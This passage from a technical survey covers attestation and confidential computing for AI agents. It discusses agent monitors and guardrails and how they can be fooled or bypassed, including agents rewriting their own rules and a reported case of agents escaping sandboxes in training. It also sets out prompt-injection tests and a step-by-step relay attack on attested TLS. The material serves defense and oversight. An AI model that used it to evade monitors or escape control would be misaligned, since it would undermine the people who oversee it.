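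Duddu and colleagues built a prototype on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. They tested it with three executor models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, using 400 cases across 40 simulated applications and rule-breaking variants of those cases.

| Check | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the next planned tool call? | Hash comparison | Blocked every deviation and no permitted call |
| Are the system calls permitted? | Monitor and kernel filters | Monitor alone stopped 74% of violations; with the filters, 100% |
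| Has the task reached a time limit, resource limit or stop signal? | Fixed condition | Correct in every case |
| Do privacy laws permit this disclosure? | Language-model judge | Blocked 81.8–100% of unlawful disclosures; allowed 90–96% of lawful ones |

The fixed rules' perfect scores follow from their design. A changed recipient always changes the hash, so the tests mainly confirm that the program works. However, the monitor also blocks harmless steps that the planner did not foresee, such as a second search after the first finds nothing. Duddu and colleagues accept this because a regulator can use the share of blocked actions to judge whether an agent is ready for release.

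The judge, a language model called Qwen3.5-9B, is much less reliable than the fixed rules. It receives five facts about each disclosure: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the kind of information and the terms of the transfer. It might allow a hospital's agent to send laboratory results to an insurer for payment, but not to a marketing company. When the executor was Gemma-3-12B, about 18% of unlawful disclosures got through, and the signed graph would record each of them as allowed. The attestation proves which judge gave an answer, but the answer can still be wrong. *KNOX* concludes that the monitor prevents any deviation, but this is true only of the fixed rules.

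KNOX's monitor sees tool calls but not what happens inside a tool, so KNOX relies on the kernel to filter system calls and file access there. The planner's manifest determines these filters, but the TDX report does not directly show that KNOX installed them, so a verifier has to infer this from the measured code. The researchers suggest extending a runtime register with each filter as KNOX applies it, but they have not built this.

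With all four checks active, KNOX's checking, hashing and signing added at most 0.083% to the running time for a single agent and 0.419% for several agents. These increases are measured against an agent already running in a TEE and do not include the judge's own inference time.

The design assumes that an attacker can plant instructions in outside material but cannot choose the user's prompt or tamper with the models. The tools in the tests were functions that returned placeholder answers, so the results show little about how KNOX handles the unpredictable replies of real services. A manifest for each task is also not enough to guarantee a permanent limit, because the planner will authorise a terminal if a prompt calls for one. An operator who promises never to use a terminal has to leave it off the list from which the planner chooses. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes another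 system, which checks the actions of agents on shared supercomputers against their authorised jobs.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Some developers want to keep their agent's instructions private but prove that a public safety filter, or guardrail, checks what the agent does. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts the guardrail in an open-source wrapper program inside a Nitro enclave. The enclave measures the wrapper at launch and loads the private agent afterwards. The wrapper provides the agent's only connection to a language model, so it can apply the guardrail to every input, output and tool call. The attestation document contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's question and the agent's response.

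The researchers simulated tampering by changing the guardrail's code in 10 trials, one byte of the attestation document in 100 and the response in 100. Verification caught every change. Hashes and signatures should always catch such changes, so the tests show that the system works as designed. The tests did not include an agent that attacks the wrapper from inside.

Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. One content check, for example, took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Producing the attestation document took about another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. A small machine that can run the same agent without an enclave costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. Most of the difference arises because the enclave has to hold its whole system in memory, which requires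 a larger machine.

A valid proof is weak evidence that the response is safe. In the test, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), so about 46 of every 100 would pass with a valid proof. Its precision was 0.59, so about 41 of every 100 items it flagged were harmless. A dishonest developer can get unsafe text through more often than these figures suggest, because the guardrail is public and the developer can test prompts against it in private until one passes. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

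Users should also check what the document covers. The version the researchers built for Telegram includes the agent's response but omits the question, so a developer could present an attested "No" from one conversation as the answer to a different question.

The private agent is a further risk because the enclave does not measure it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions, not code, from the developer.

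### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

KNOX also runs the executor and its monitor in the same confidential virtual machine, so an agent that took over that machine's kernel could rewrite both the rules and the record. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's reports of several cases of agents escaping their sandboxes during training as a reason to take this threat seriously. Designers have tried two ways of separating an agent from the program that supervises it.

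The first approach is to divide one virtual machine into privilege levels, which AMD's SEV-SNP supports in hardware. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system in which many agents share a virtual machine at the lowest privilege level. A supervisor at a higher level checks their tool calls and messages against a policy and writes a tamper-evident log. The main advantage is efficiency, since a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds to start, and one server can run only about 500 of them.

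Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. The supervisor's machine handles every file and network request, and trusted firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else. Even an agent that controls its own kernel can reach only the destinations that the supervisor allows. The supervisor keeps the passwords and access keys. The agent receives fake ones, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in approved requests.

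The supervisor's attestation report covers the supervisor's own software, the identity of the agent's machine and the restriction on sharing memory. The supervisor also sends a log of file and network activity to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The supervisor doesn't open a new encrypted web connection until the ledger has stored the record. A booking website could use this evidence to confirm that a request came from an agent working under a known policy.

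Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks, six times each. Average completion time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%, and to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. Local processing time rose by 33%, but most of each task was spent waiting for the model. The design needs Arm's new confidential computing hardware, which no commercial processor had at the time. The researchers emulated it on a small development board, so the figures are approximate. They expect a version for AMD's SEV-SNP to be difficult. Airlock also cannot prevent an agent from misusing a service that its policy allows, the same problem as the clause in the company search.

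*Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design for agents that communicate across several clouds. Each agent runs in its own confidential virtual machine, and all of its traffic passes through a guard in a separate one. The guards check each other's attestation before releasing any data. The paper is a short design proposal and reports no tests.

Separation still leaves the supervisor open to attack through the requests it processes. A malformed request could exploit a bug and overwrite part of the supervisor's memory without changing its launch measurement. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues) addresses this by having a more privileged part of the TEE hash every input that a program receives. The user then compares the result with a hash of the inputs they expected. This works for training on a published dataset, but not for an agent that browses the web, because the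 user cannot know in advance what the agent will read.

### When the model runs somewhere else

Airlock's tests used GPT-6.1 Sol through OpenAI's API, so the model ran on OpenAI's servers, outside both protected machines. Proof-of-Guardrail has the same gap, and there it affects the guardrail as well as the agent:

| Part | Where it ran | What the attestation supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper and guardrail program | Nitro enclave | The exact code |
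| Private agent | Nitro enclave, loaded after launch | That the measured wrapper supervised it |
| GPT-5.1, the agent's model | Outside API | Which service the wrapper contacted and which model it requested |
| Llama Guard 3, the guardrail's model | OpenRouter's API | Which service the wrapper contacted and which model it requested |

The measured wrapper can request GPT-5.1 and check that it is connected to the right company's server, but it cannot check which model responds. The provider could substitute a cheaper model, change the system prompt, store the conversation or give the model tools, and the enclave's attestation would remain valid. Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust each outside service.

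An attested gateway can partly close this gap. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a router, a service that forwards an agent's requests to one of several model providers. Ordinary routers can read and alter everything they forward. In this design, a small relay in a Nitro enclave handles the text, while the untrusted host manages accounts and billing. The client's software sends a prompt only after verifying the enclave. The relay adds about 6 milliseconds to a small request.

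The measured image contains the list of permitted destinations. The host picks one by name and cannot supply an address. With three valid choices, the host controls at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per request. The host still carries the packets and could deliver them to the wrong machine, but that machine would need a valid certificate for the provider's name before the relay sent it any text. The relay accepts any such certificate from a recognised certificate authority, so an attacker who compromised such an authority could impersonate the provider.

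The relay is 851 lines long, short enough for customers to review. To test this, the researchers planted ten faults in the code and asked two AI coding assistants to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the faults Codex missed was a destination mismatch, the kind of fault that would undermine a claim about network connections.

Because the relay doesn't alter requests or responses, it protects them on the way to and from the provider, but it cannot attest a provider that does not run in a TEE. Closing that gap requires the model to run in attested hardware too. Omega uses a confidential H100 that its own software attests. Its design also calls for measuring and authenticating outside tools before they can influence an agent, although external services remain outside its trusted computing base. Alternatively, the relay could demand an attestation report from the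 provider and forward requests only if the measurement is on an approved list. The researchers propose this check, but their prototype does not implement it. Until providers offer such reports, the operator of a service built on an outside API can prove where the service sends a prompt and which model it requests, and should claim only that.

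## Checking the evidence as an outside party

Suppose the contract summariser's operator has built everything described so far, and a law firm wants to confirm this before using the service. The firm's software requests the attestation evidence, runs a fixed list of checks and sends a contract only if they all pass.

### The procedure

1. Send the service a new random number, called a nonce, and require the signed evidence to include it. Otherwise the operator could save a report from an approved machine, change the software and keep presenting the old report. The nonce has to come from the client. A machine that picks its own can prepare reports in advance, as Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, points out. Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes attestation software that always sent the same number,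 so an attacker could stockpile valid reports before tampering with a machine.
2. Check the report's signature and every certificate up to the chip maker's root, then check that the maker has revoked none of them. Without the signature check, the operator could write the report itself. Without the revocation check, it could sign with a key that the maker knows someone has stolen.
3. Compare the firmware versions with the chip maker's signed data. An operator could otherwise keep old firmware and use a published flaw to read the machine's memory.
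4. Confirm that debug mode is off on the CPU and the GPU. Debug commands can let the host read the memory of a machine whose measurements are all correct.
5. Compare the measurements with reference values from an independent source, such as a transparency log or an auditor's own build. If the client accepts reference values from the server it is checking, the operator can run anything and supply matching hashes.
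6. Check the GPU's report along with the CPU's, and confirm that the CPU's report covers it. Otherwise the operator could process the contract on an unprotected GPU.
7. Confirm that the key at the other end of the connection is the one in the report. Otherwise the operator could put its own machine in between, pass along a genuine report and read every contract.
8. Apply a written acceptance policy that gives the required value of each field and treats a missing field as a failure. Without one, the operator can talk the firm's staff into exceptions. Software makes the same mistake: in August 2026 Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, disclosed that its checker could accept AMD evidence with an empty or missing REPORT_DATA field, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues record in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026). That error skips steps 1 and 7 together.
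9. Repeat the checks after every update and restart, and at regular intervals. Otherwise the operator could pass once and then start different software.

Step 5 needs care because the launch measurement may cover little of the software. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes AMD machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud where the measurement covers only the Azure firmware that runs a virtual TPM. The virtual TPM's registers cover the kernel, its command line and the container policy, so the client has to compare the register values too. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* notes that these values change with every component update, so the check can reject legitimate machines and staff may be tempted to switch it off.

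A policy hash can also match when a container image has been substituted. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list a critical advisory from August 2026 in which Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies its Contrast tool generates did not detect every substituted image.

### A passing report and a failing one

The contract summariser runs on an AMD SEV-SNP machine with one B200 GPU. The REPORT_DATA field in the machine's attestation report holds H(n ‖ K ‖ H(G)), where n is the firm's nonce, K the service's public key and G the GPU's report. The firm checks the service on Monday and again on Thursday, after the operator restarts it. The values here are invented and shortened.

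| Check | Required | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Chain to AMD's root, none revoked | Pass | Pass |
| Firmware version | 24 or later | 25 | 25 |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | **On** |
| Launch measurement | 5e2a… | 5e2a… | 5e2a… |
| GPU report | Matches NVIDIA's reference values, debug mode off | Pass | Pass |
| REPORT_DATA | Same as the client's own calculation | a81c… and a81c… | **70d4… and c93e…** |
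| Decision | | Send the contract | Send nothing |

On Thursday the launch measurement is still correct because the debug setting is in the separate POLICY field. Software that compared only the measurement would send the contract to a machine whose memory the host can read.

The REPORT_DATA mismatch means that the machine hashed a different nonce, key or GPU report from the ones the client has. The hash alone doesn't show which one differs, so the firm should treat all three as unproven. It should wait until a new report passes, because the contract would be exposed even if the cause were innocent. For example, an engineer might have turned on debugging to investigate a crash and put a load balancer with its own key in front of the service.

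Some results fall between pass and fail. Intel's data can mark a TDX machine's firmware as "OutOfDate", which Cohere treats as a warning because its seriousness depends on which security advisories apply. The firm's policy might allow 14 days to install an ordinary update and none for one that fixes a flaw that exposes memory.

### Who judges the evidence

The law firm can check the evidence with its own software or rely on an outside service. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes both options for Model Vault Encrypted, the AI company's attested inference service. In both cases, the customer runs a small proxy on its own machine. The proxy encrypts requests to a key that the confidential virtual machine generated, so the load balancer handles only ciphertext.

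| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the CPU evidence | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority, a service that Intel runs |
| What the proxy receives | The raw evidence | A token that Intel has signed |
| How the proxy knows it is recent | It sends a new nonce each time it fetches the encryption key | The token expires after a few minutes |
| Where the acceptance policy is | In a signed public release that the proxy downloads | Registered with Intel, which puts its hash in the token |
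| Who judges the GPU evidence | NVIDIA's service, whose result the proxy checks | NVIDIA's service, whose result goes into the token |

The AMD arrangement follows the background-check model, and the Intel arrangement follows the passport model. In the passport model, anyone who took control of the token service could approve a bad machine, but Intel offers customers evidence that the service ran unmodified inside SGX enclaves. The extra risk is also modest for TDX customers, because they have to trust Intel's chips anyway. A token can stay valid for a few minutes after the machine's state changes. However, if the private key is held only in memory, a restart destroys it, and the machine can no longer read requests encrypted to that key.

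A customer that distrusts Cohere has a larger problem in both arrangements, because Cohere supplies the proxy and publishes the policies. Cohere answers that the service's code is public and reproducible, but a customer becomes independent of Cohere only if it, or someone it trusts, rebuilds the image, compares the measurements and reviews the proxy.

Cohere's web app also shows a green shield beside each attested model. Cohere warns customers not to treat the shield as proof, because nothing ties the display to the connection that carries their data. The same applies to any status page that an operator hosts.

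### Verifying one machine and reaching another

Step 7, the key check, is the hardest to get right. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, starts with a handshake. The client and server exchange fresh public values and use them to compute a shared secret. The server signs a record of the handshake with its private key, and both sides derive the keys that will encrypt their data. Some products add attestation to this handshake: the server sends its attestation report alongside its certificate or instead of it.

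In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) analysed this design with ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks. They tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and all seven allowed a relay attack, in which the client verifies a genuine machine's report but shares its encryption keys with an attacker.

| | What the machine puts in its report | Where it was used |
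|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random value from the TLS handshake | Meta's AI system for WhatsApp |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | |
| 3 | A value derived from the client's opening message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | A draft IETF standard |

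The contract summariser's H(n ‖ K ‖ H(G)) is method 6 with the GPU report added, so it has the same weakness. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker obtains the private key that matches K.
2. The firm opens a connection and sends its nonce. The attacker intercepts the connection and forwards the nonce to the genuine machine.
3. The genuine machine returns a report containing the right nonce and the right key.
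4. The attacker passes the report to the firm and signs the firm's handshake with the stolen key.
5. Every check passes, and the firm encrypts the contract with keys it shares with the attacker.

With method 1, the attacker doesn't even need the private key, because forwarding the random value is enough.

Sardar and colleagues state the missing property as a condition. If the client accepts a piece of evidence on a connection with secret x, and the machine produced that evidence on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. In the strongest version, the secret is the key that encrypts the application's data. They argue that attestation during the handshake may never meet this version. The key depends on the whole handshake, including the message that carries the evidence, so the machine has to produce the evidence before the key exists.

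*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) already warned that relay attacks are possible when nothing ties the evidence to the connection.

### How serious the weakness is

The US National Vulnerability Database's entry on Cocos AI, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, notes that an attacker must first extract the private key, for example through physical access or a side channel (a leak through timing or other physical effects). OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10, assuming local access and a highly complex attack. Cocos AI generates a new key for every connection, which leaves an attacker little time. A service that keeps one key until it restarts is easier to attack.

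An attacker who can read keys from a TEE's memory can often read the contracts there too, so the relay gains them little. The weakness matters most when only the key leaks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in which some AMD processors returned insufficiently random numbers but reported success. Software that generated keys from those numbers could have had guessable keys inside an otherwise sound TEE.

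In Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI accepts the finding. Its developers argue that the protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE, but agree that a design shouldn't depend on that alone. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) stresses that the hardware and its signed reports still work as intended. Van Lare's company, Anjuna, favours giving each machine that passes attestation a shared secret and building connections from it. This keeps out machines that never passed, but an attacker who extracts the secret from an approved machine can still impersonate that machine.

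A related problem is the diversion attack, in which an attacker who has extracted the signing key of any genuine chip redirects the firm's connection to that chip's machine and forges a matching report. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that some protocols replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learns what software is running but not whose machine it is running on. The firm should therefore also require an ordinary certificate in the operator's name. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes evidence that the machine belongs to an organisation that can keep attackers away from the hardware.

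### Repairs

The researchers disclosed the relay weakness privately in October 2025, and the CVE followed in March 2026, when Cocos AI had no patch. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype and Edgeless Systems published an advisory. The IETF draft was also withdrawn. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved its products to attestation after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable that month.

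Attesting after the handshake solves the timing problem, because both sides then have all their keys. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, use a standard TLS function, the exporter, that derives a value from the connection's secrets. For the contract summariser, the calculation becomes

e = TLS-Exporter("Attestation", n, 32)

REPORT_DATA = H(e ‖ K ‖ H(G))

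where 32 is the length of e in bytes. In the relay attack there are two connections, one from the firm to the attacker and one from the attacker to the genuine machine. They have different secrets and so give different values of e. The genuine machine puts its own value in the report, the firm calculates another, and the check fails even if the attacker has the private key for K. The firm's software has to hold the contract back until this check passes, since the encrypted connection already works by then. Sardar knows of no attack on this approach, but the formal proof was still in progress in July 2026.

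In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) propose keeping attestation inside the handshake. The attestation report includes a value derived from the messages both sides have exchanged. This approach requires no changes to applications and gives them the server's state as soon as the connection opens. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues object that the value in the report contains no shared secret and so doesn't stop relays. Four people co-wrote both proposals, so the disagreement is partly within one group of engineers.

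The responsible IETF working group had adopted no protocol by mid-September 2026, and its only adopted document is a paper on security goals and use cases (IETF, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*). In the meantime, the contract summariser's operator should use the exporter. For services whose software can't be changed, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting the server's fresh public value from the handshake and blocking the client's outgoing data until that check succeeds.

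### Replies altered on the way back

If the encrypted connection ends at a load balancer or router outside the TEE, software there can alter a summary before it reaches the law firm. It could change "liability is uncapped" to "liability is capped", and the firm would have no way to notice. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes worse cases for coding agents. A malicious router can replace a package in an installation command with a harmful one of a similar name. It can be set to do this only after a chosen keyword appears, so that routine tests find nothing.

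Encryption that ends inside the TEE prevents this. The firm encrypts the contract to the attested key, and the gateway encrypts the summary before it leaves. Modern encryption also detects tampering, so if a router alters the ciphertext, the firm's software rejects the reply.

This protection ends when the firm decrypts the summary. If the firm forwards it to a client who doubts its origin, the client needs a signature to check. The gateway can generate a signing key pair inside the TEE, include the public key in its attestation report and issue a signed receipt with each summary. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) defines a format for such receipts. The signature covers hashes of the request and the reply, so nobody can pass off a genuine summary of one contract as a summary of another.

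Services often send a long reply in pieces, and someone could cut off the end. Guan's format hashes the pieces into a chain, as KNOX does with tool calls, but starts the chain from the hash of the request. The last piece carries a signature over the chain's final hash. If a summary has 40 pieces and a router drops the last three, which list the risks, the other 37 are still genuine, but the missing signature shows that the reply is incomplete. The client can also have the signature cover the absence of a field. If the firm's request contained no list of tools, a router that added one would cause a mismatch.

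A receipt shows only that the holder of the signing key linked this request to this reply. Guan says it doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt. The firm therefore needs to keep both the receipt and the attestation report that covers the signing key.

### How a regulator's check differs

A regulator needs to know whether the operator kept to its claims on every machine for months, including for customers who never checked, whereas a law firm sending a contract needs to know only about its own connection at that moment. The regulator therefore needs a list of the operator's machines, every release that ran on them and stored evidence from each restart. That evidence should include the nonces, the GPU reports and the revocation lists in force at the time, because a certificate that was valid then may no longer be valid when the regulator checks it.

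A regulator may have powers that customers lack, such as the right to demand source code or inspect a data centre. But an operator that recognises the regulator's request can send it to a compliant machine, so the regulator should also test through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results with customers' reports and receipts.

A regulator also has to expect deliberate concealment. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, considers a company whose model keeps learning in use. The company must stop for a new review whenever it reports a significant change, so it has a reason to change the model without reporting it. Nagaraj proves that monitoring with any finite sensitivity will miss some sufficiently small changes to the weights. A root hash doesn't have this limit, but it can't reveal a second copy of the model on a machine the operator never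 declared. It therefore makes sense to apply Nagaraj's recommendation of continuous monitoring and periodic invasive audits to attested services too.

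## Attesting properties when the code or weights are secret

Suppose the contract summariser's operator replaces its open-weight model with a private one, trained on contracts that its own lawyers have annotated. The claims about memory, tools and network connections still hold, because they rest on measured code and rules that reviewers can read. But the law firms can no longer examine the model on their own machines to find out, for example, whether an instruction hidden in a contract can make it leave a clause out of its summary. If the operator later makes the gateway's code secret too, the firms lose their grounds for believing the claims about memory and tools.

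### Properties instead of hashes

In 2004 Sadeghi and Stüble argued in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that a checker rarely cares which exact software a machine runs, only whether the machine has some property, such as keeping processes strictly apart or complying with privacy law. Their concerns were mostly practical and commercial. Nobody can analyse every operating system at every patch level, so content companies might accept only a few mainstream configurations and shut out Linux. Each update would also change the hash and could lock users out of data tied to the old one. The same argument extends to secret software, where, as Imamura points out, the checker learns only that something with a given hash is running.

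Sadeghi and Stüble's answer, property attestation, relies on a trusted third party that evaluates a configuration and signs a certificate:

cert = Sign(k; C, P)

Here k is the third party's private key, C the hash of the configuration and P the property. The hardware shows that the machine's configuration hashes to C, the certificate links C to P, and the checker concludes that the machine has P. With additional cryptography, the machine can prove that it holds a valid certificate without revealing C, so the checker can't discriminate against particular products.

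Sadeghi and Stüble left open how the third party should evaluate the property. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) developed the idea into a full protocol, but Imamura objects that its certificates prove only that the third party signed them, not that it inspected anything. The third party also has to see the code, which a company with secret software may not allow.

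### Attestable builds and attestable audits

Imamura's design, published in October 2026, replaces the third party with two public programs that run inside TEEs. One performs an attestable build, an idea that Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. It compiles the secret source code and signs a statement linking the source to the resulting binary. The other performs an attestable audit. It tests the same source and signs a statement linking the source to the verdicts. The two statements are:

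Build: (h_S, h_C, m_B)

Audit: (h_S, h_C, h_X, T, V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h_S | Hash of the source code |
| h_C | Hash of the build configuration |
| m_B | Measurement of the compiled binary |
| h_X | Hash of any private supporting material |
| T | The audit's configuration, in full |
| V | The audit's verdicts |

Each program puts the hash of its statement in REPORT_DATA, and the hardware signs the report. If m is the measurement in the running service's own report, the chain is

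m = m_B → h_S → V under T

In words, the verifier works through it as follows:

1. It checks the live report and notes the service's measurement.
2. It checks the build certificate and confirms that the certified binary has that measurement.
3. It checks the audit certificate and confirms that both certificates name the same source and build configuration.
4. It concludes that the running binary came from source code that produced these verdicts.

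For steps 2 and 3, the verifier computes the expected measurements of the build and audit programs from their public releases. It never sees the service's source or binary. A hash conceals its input only if the input is hard to guess, so if a build configuration has only a few plausible settings, someone could identify it by hashing each possibility.

The audit can use any automated method, including fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs), AI code review and formal verification. A company could submit a formal proof about data retention, and the audit program would check it without publishing it.

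The build does not need to be reproducible, because hardware attestation links the source to the binary. Reproducibility helps if the chip maker revokes the firmware on which the certificates were issued. The operator then has to repeat the build and the audit, and must also redeploy the service if the new binary has a different measurement.

The build and audit tools become part of the trusted computing base. A compiler that inserts a backdoor would defeat the scheme, so Imamura requires both tools to be open to inspection. A source audit may miss libraries that the service loads at runtime, so those need separate measurements. Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machines, because the developer has a motive to forge certificates and another host might try to steal the code.

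Imamura's prototype covers a small part of this design. It runs in an SGX enclave on a Microsoft Azure machine, using Gramine, software that lets ordinary programs run inside SGX. It checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, an open-source tool that looks for common security mistakes. It then places a hash of the verdicts and the script's own hash in REPORT_DATA. The prototype shows that existing audit tools can produce a hardware-signed certificate. It does not include an attestable build or link a certificate to a live service.

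### Benchmarks on secret weights

Model weights are not compiled, so a test of a secret model needs no build certificate. The audit statement becomes (h_W, T, V), where h_W is the hash of the weights. The measured inference server reports the hash of the weights it has loaded.

*Attestable Audits* describes a working version for benchmarks. The model's provider encrypts the weights to an attested enclave, and an auditor does the same with the test code and data, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and publishes the score in a transparency log, with an attestation covering the weights and the test. When the service later starts, its own enclave downloads this record, hashes the weights it receives and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the record. The published pseudocode signs the hashes of the weights and test but omits the score. Implementations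 need to sign the score too, or someone could attach a different one.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quantised to 4 bits, in an AWS Nitro enclave with four processor cores. They used 500 prompts each from the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (requests for short summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the quantised model outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

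| | Nitro enclave | Ordinary CPU, four cores | L40S GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU because it needed a larger machine to provide the same four cores. By the prices in the table, it cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that ratio compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. At these speeds, a 100,000-token test would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Most of this penalty comes from running the model on a CPU, and confidential GPUs avoid it.

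### Attesting training and data

A benchmark score says nothing about how the developer made the model. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, extended attestation to training. In their system, a Python program inside an SGX enclave hashes its inputs, performs a task, hashes the results and has the hardware sign the record. Separate enclaves can attest:

- the make-up of a dataset, such as the proportion of women in it;
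- that a given dataset and settings produced a given model;
- the model's accuracy, fairness or robustness on a test set;
- that the model gave a certain output for a certain input.

These records can be joined through the hashes they share. If one record links a dataset to a model and another links that model to an accuracy score, a customer learns both facts without seeing the data or the weights. An outside body can add signed certificates for facts that no computation can establish, such as where the data came from.

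The largest model in the tests had 14.7 million parameters. Attestation added at most 0.35% to the time for training or measuring accuracy. For single predictions, it added between 40% and nearly 4,000%, because some predictions took less than a millisecond and the hardware's signature took 23 to 32 milliseconds. A faster method is to attest a signing key once and sign each prediction with it, which takes less than 5 milliseconds per prediction.

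Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, adapted the approach to language models on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Their main difficulty was that training datasets can be too large for protected memory. The program has to read records from the host's disk in random order, and the host could alter them between reads. An ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for each order. The system instead multiplies the hashes of all n records:

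M = h(d_1 ‖ 1) × h(d_2 ‖ 2) × … × h(d_n ‖ n) mod q

Here d_i is record i, h turns a record and its position into a number, and q is a large prime. In a toy version with q = 97 and three records that hash to 5, 8 and 11, the product is 440, which leaves a remainder of 52 when divided by 97. The remainder is the same whatever order the program reads the records in. If the host replaces the second record with one that hashes to 9, the remainder becomes 10. Including the position in the hash stops the host from supplying one record in place of another. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once.

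The following figures compare each task's running time with its time on the same TDX machine without this attestation. They are higher than the paper's percentages because the paper divides the extra time by the attested run's time, which is longer. The difference is largest for single questions, where the paper's figure is 46–66%.

| Task | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 5.9% |
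| Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, data on disk | 1.4–2.1% |
| MMLU test, data in protected memory | 0.9–2.6% |
| MMLU test, data on disk | 8–13% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 4–13% |
| Single-question inference | 84–198% |

Single questions are slow because the system hashes the whole model each time, which takes 27 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. A service that checks its weights as it loads them avoids this delay.

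Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the hardware. They show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes just to verify one training step of VGG11, an image model far smaller than any of these language models.

They also modelled their protocol in Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, and proved that the host cannot forge or alter a record without detection. The model treats the confidential virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit, so the proof does not rule out pairing a CPU report with the wrong GPU.

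### A private model in the contract summariser

The operator wants to reassure the law firms that its private model ignores instructions hidden in contracts. An auditor writes a test of 200 contracts, each with a planted instruction to leave out one clause, and the model passes if it follows none of these instructions. The values below are invented.

The operator packs the private weights into a disk image with the root hash e84b…. A public audit program runs in a confidential virtual machine with a B200 GPU, reads the image through dm-verity and processes the 200 contracts. The hardware signs a certificate stating that the model with root hash e84b… followed none of the 200 instructions. In March a law firm checks the live service and finds the same root hash in its measured configuration file. In April the operator edits the system prompt so that summaries follow any formatting notes in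 the contract.

| Item | Audit | Service in March | Service in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | e84b… | e84b… | e84b… |
| Engine image | 41ab… | 41ab… | 41ab… |
| System prompt | c07d… | c07d… | **f35a…** |
| Does the test result apply? | | Yes | **Unknown** |

The audit and the service have to hash the weights the same way. If the audit program had hashed each file separately while the service used a root hash for the whole disk, identical weights would have produced different values. A firm that compared only the weights would accept the service in April, even though the new prompt tells the model to follow some of the text in a contract.

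### How much a passed test supports

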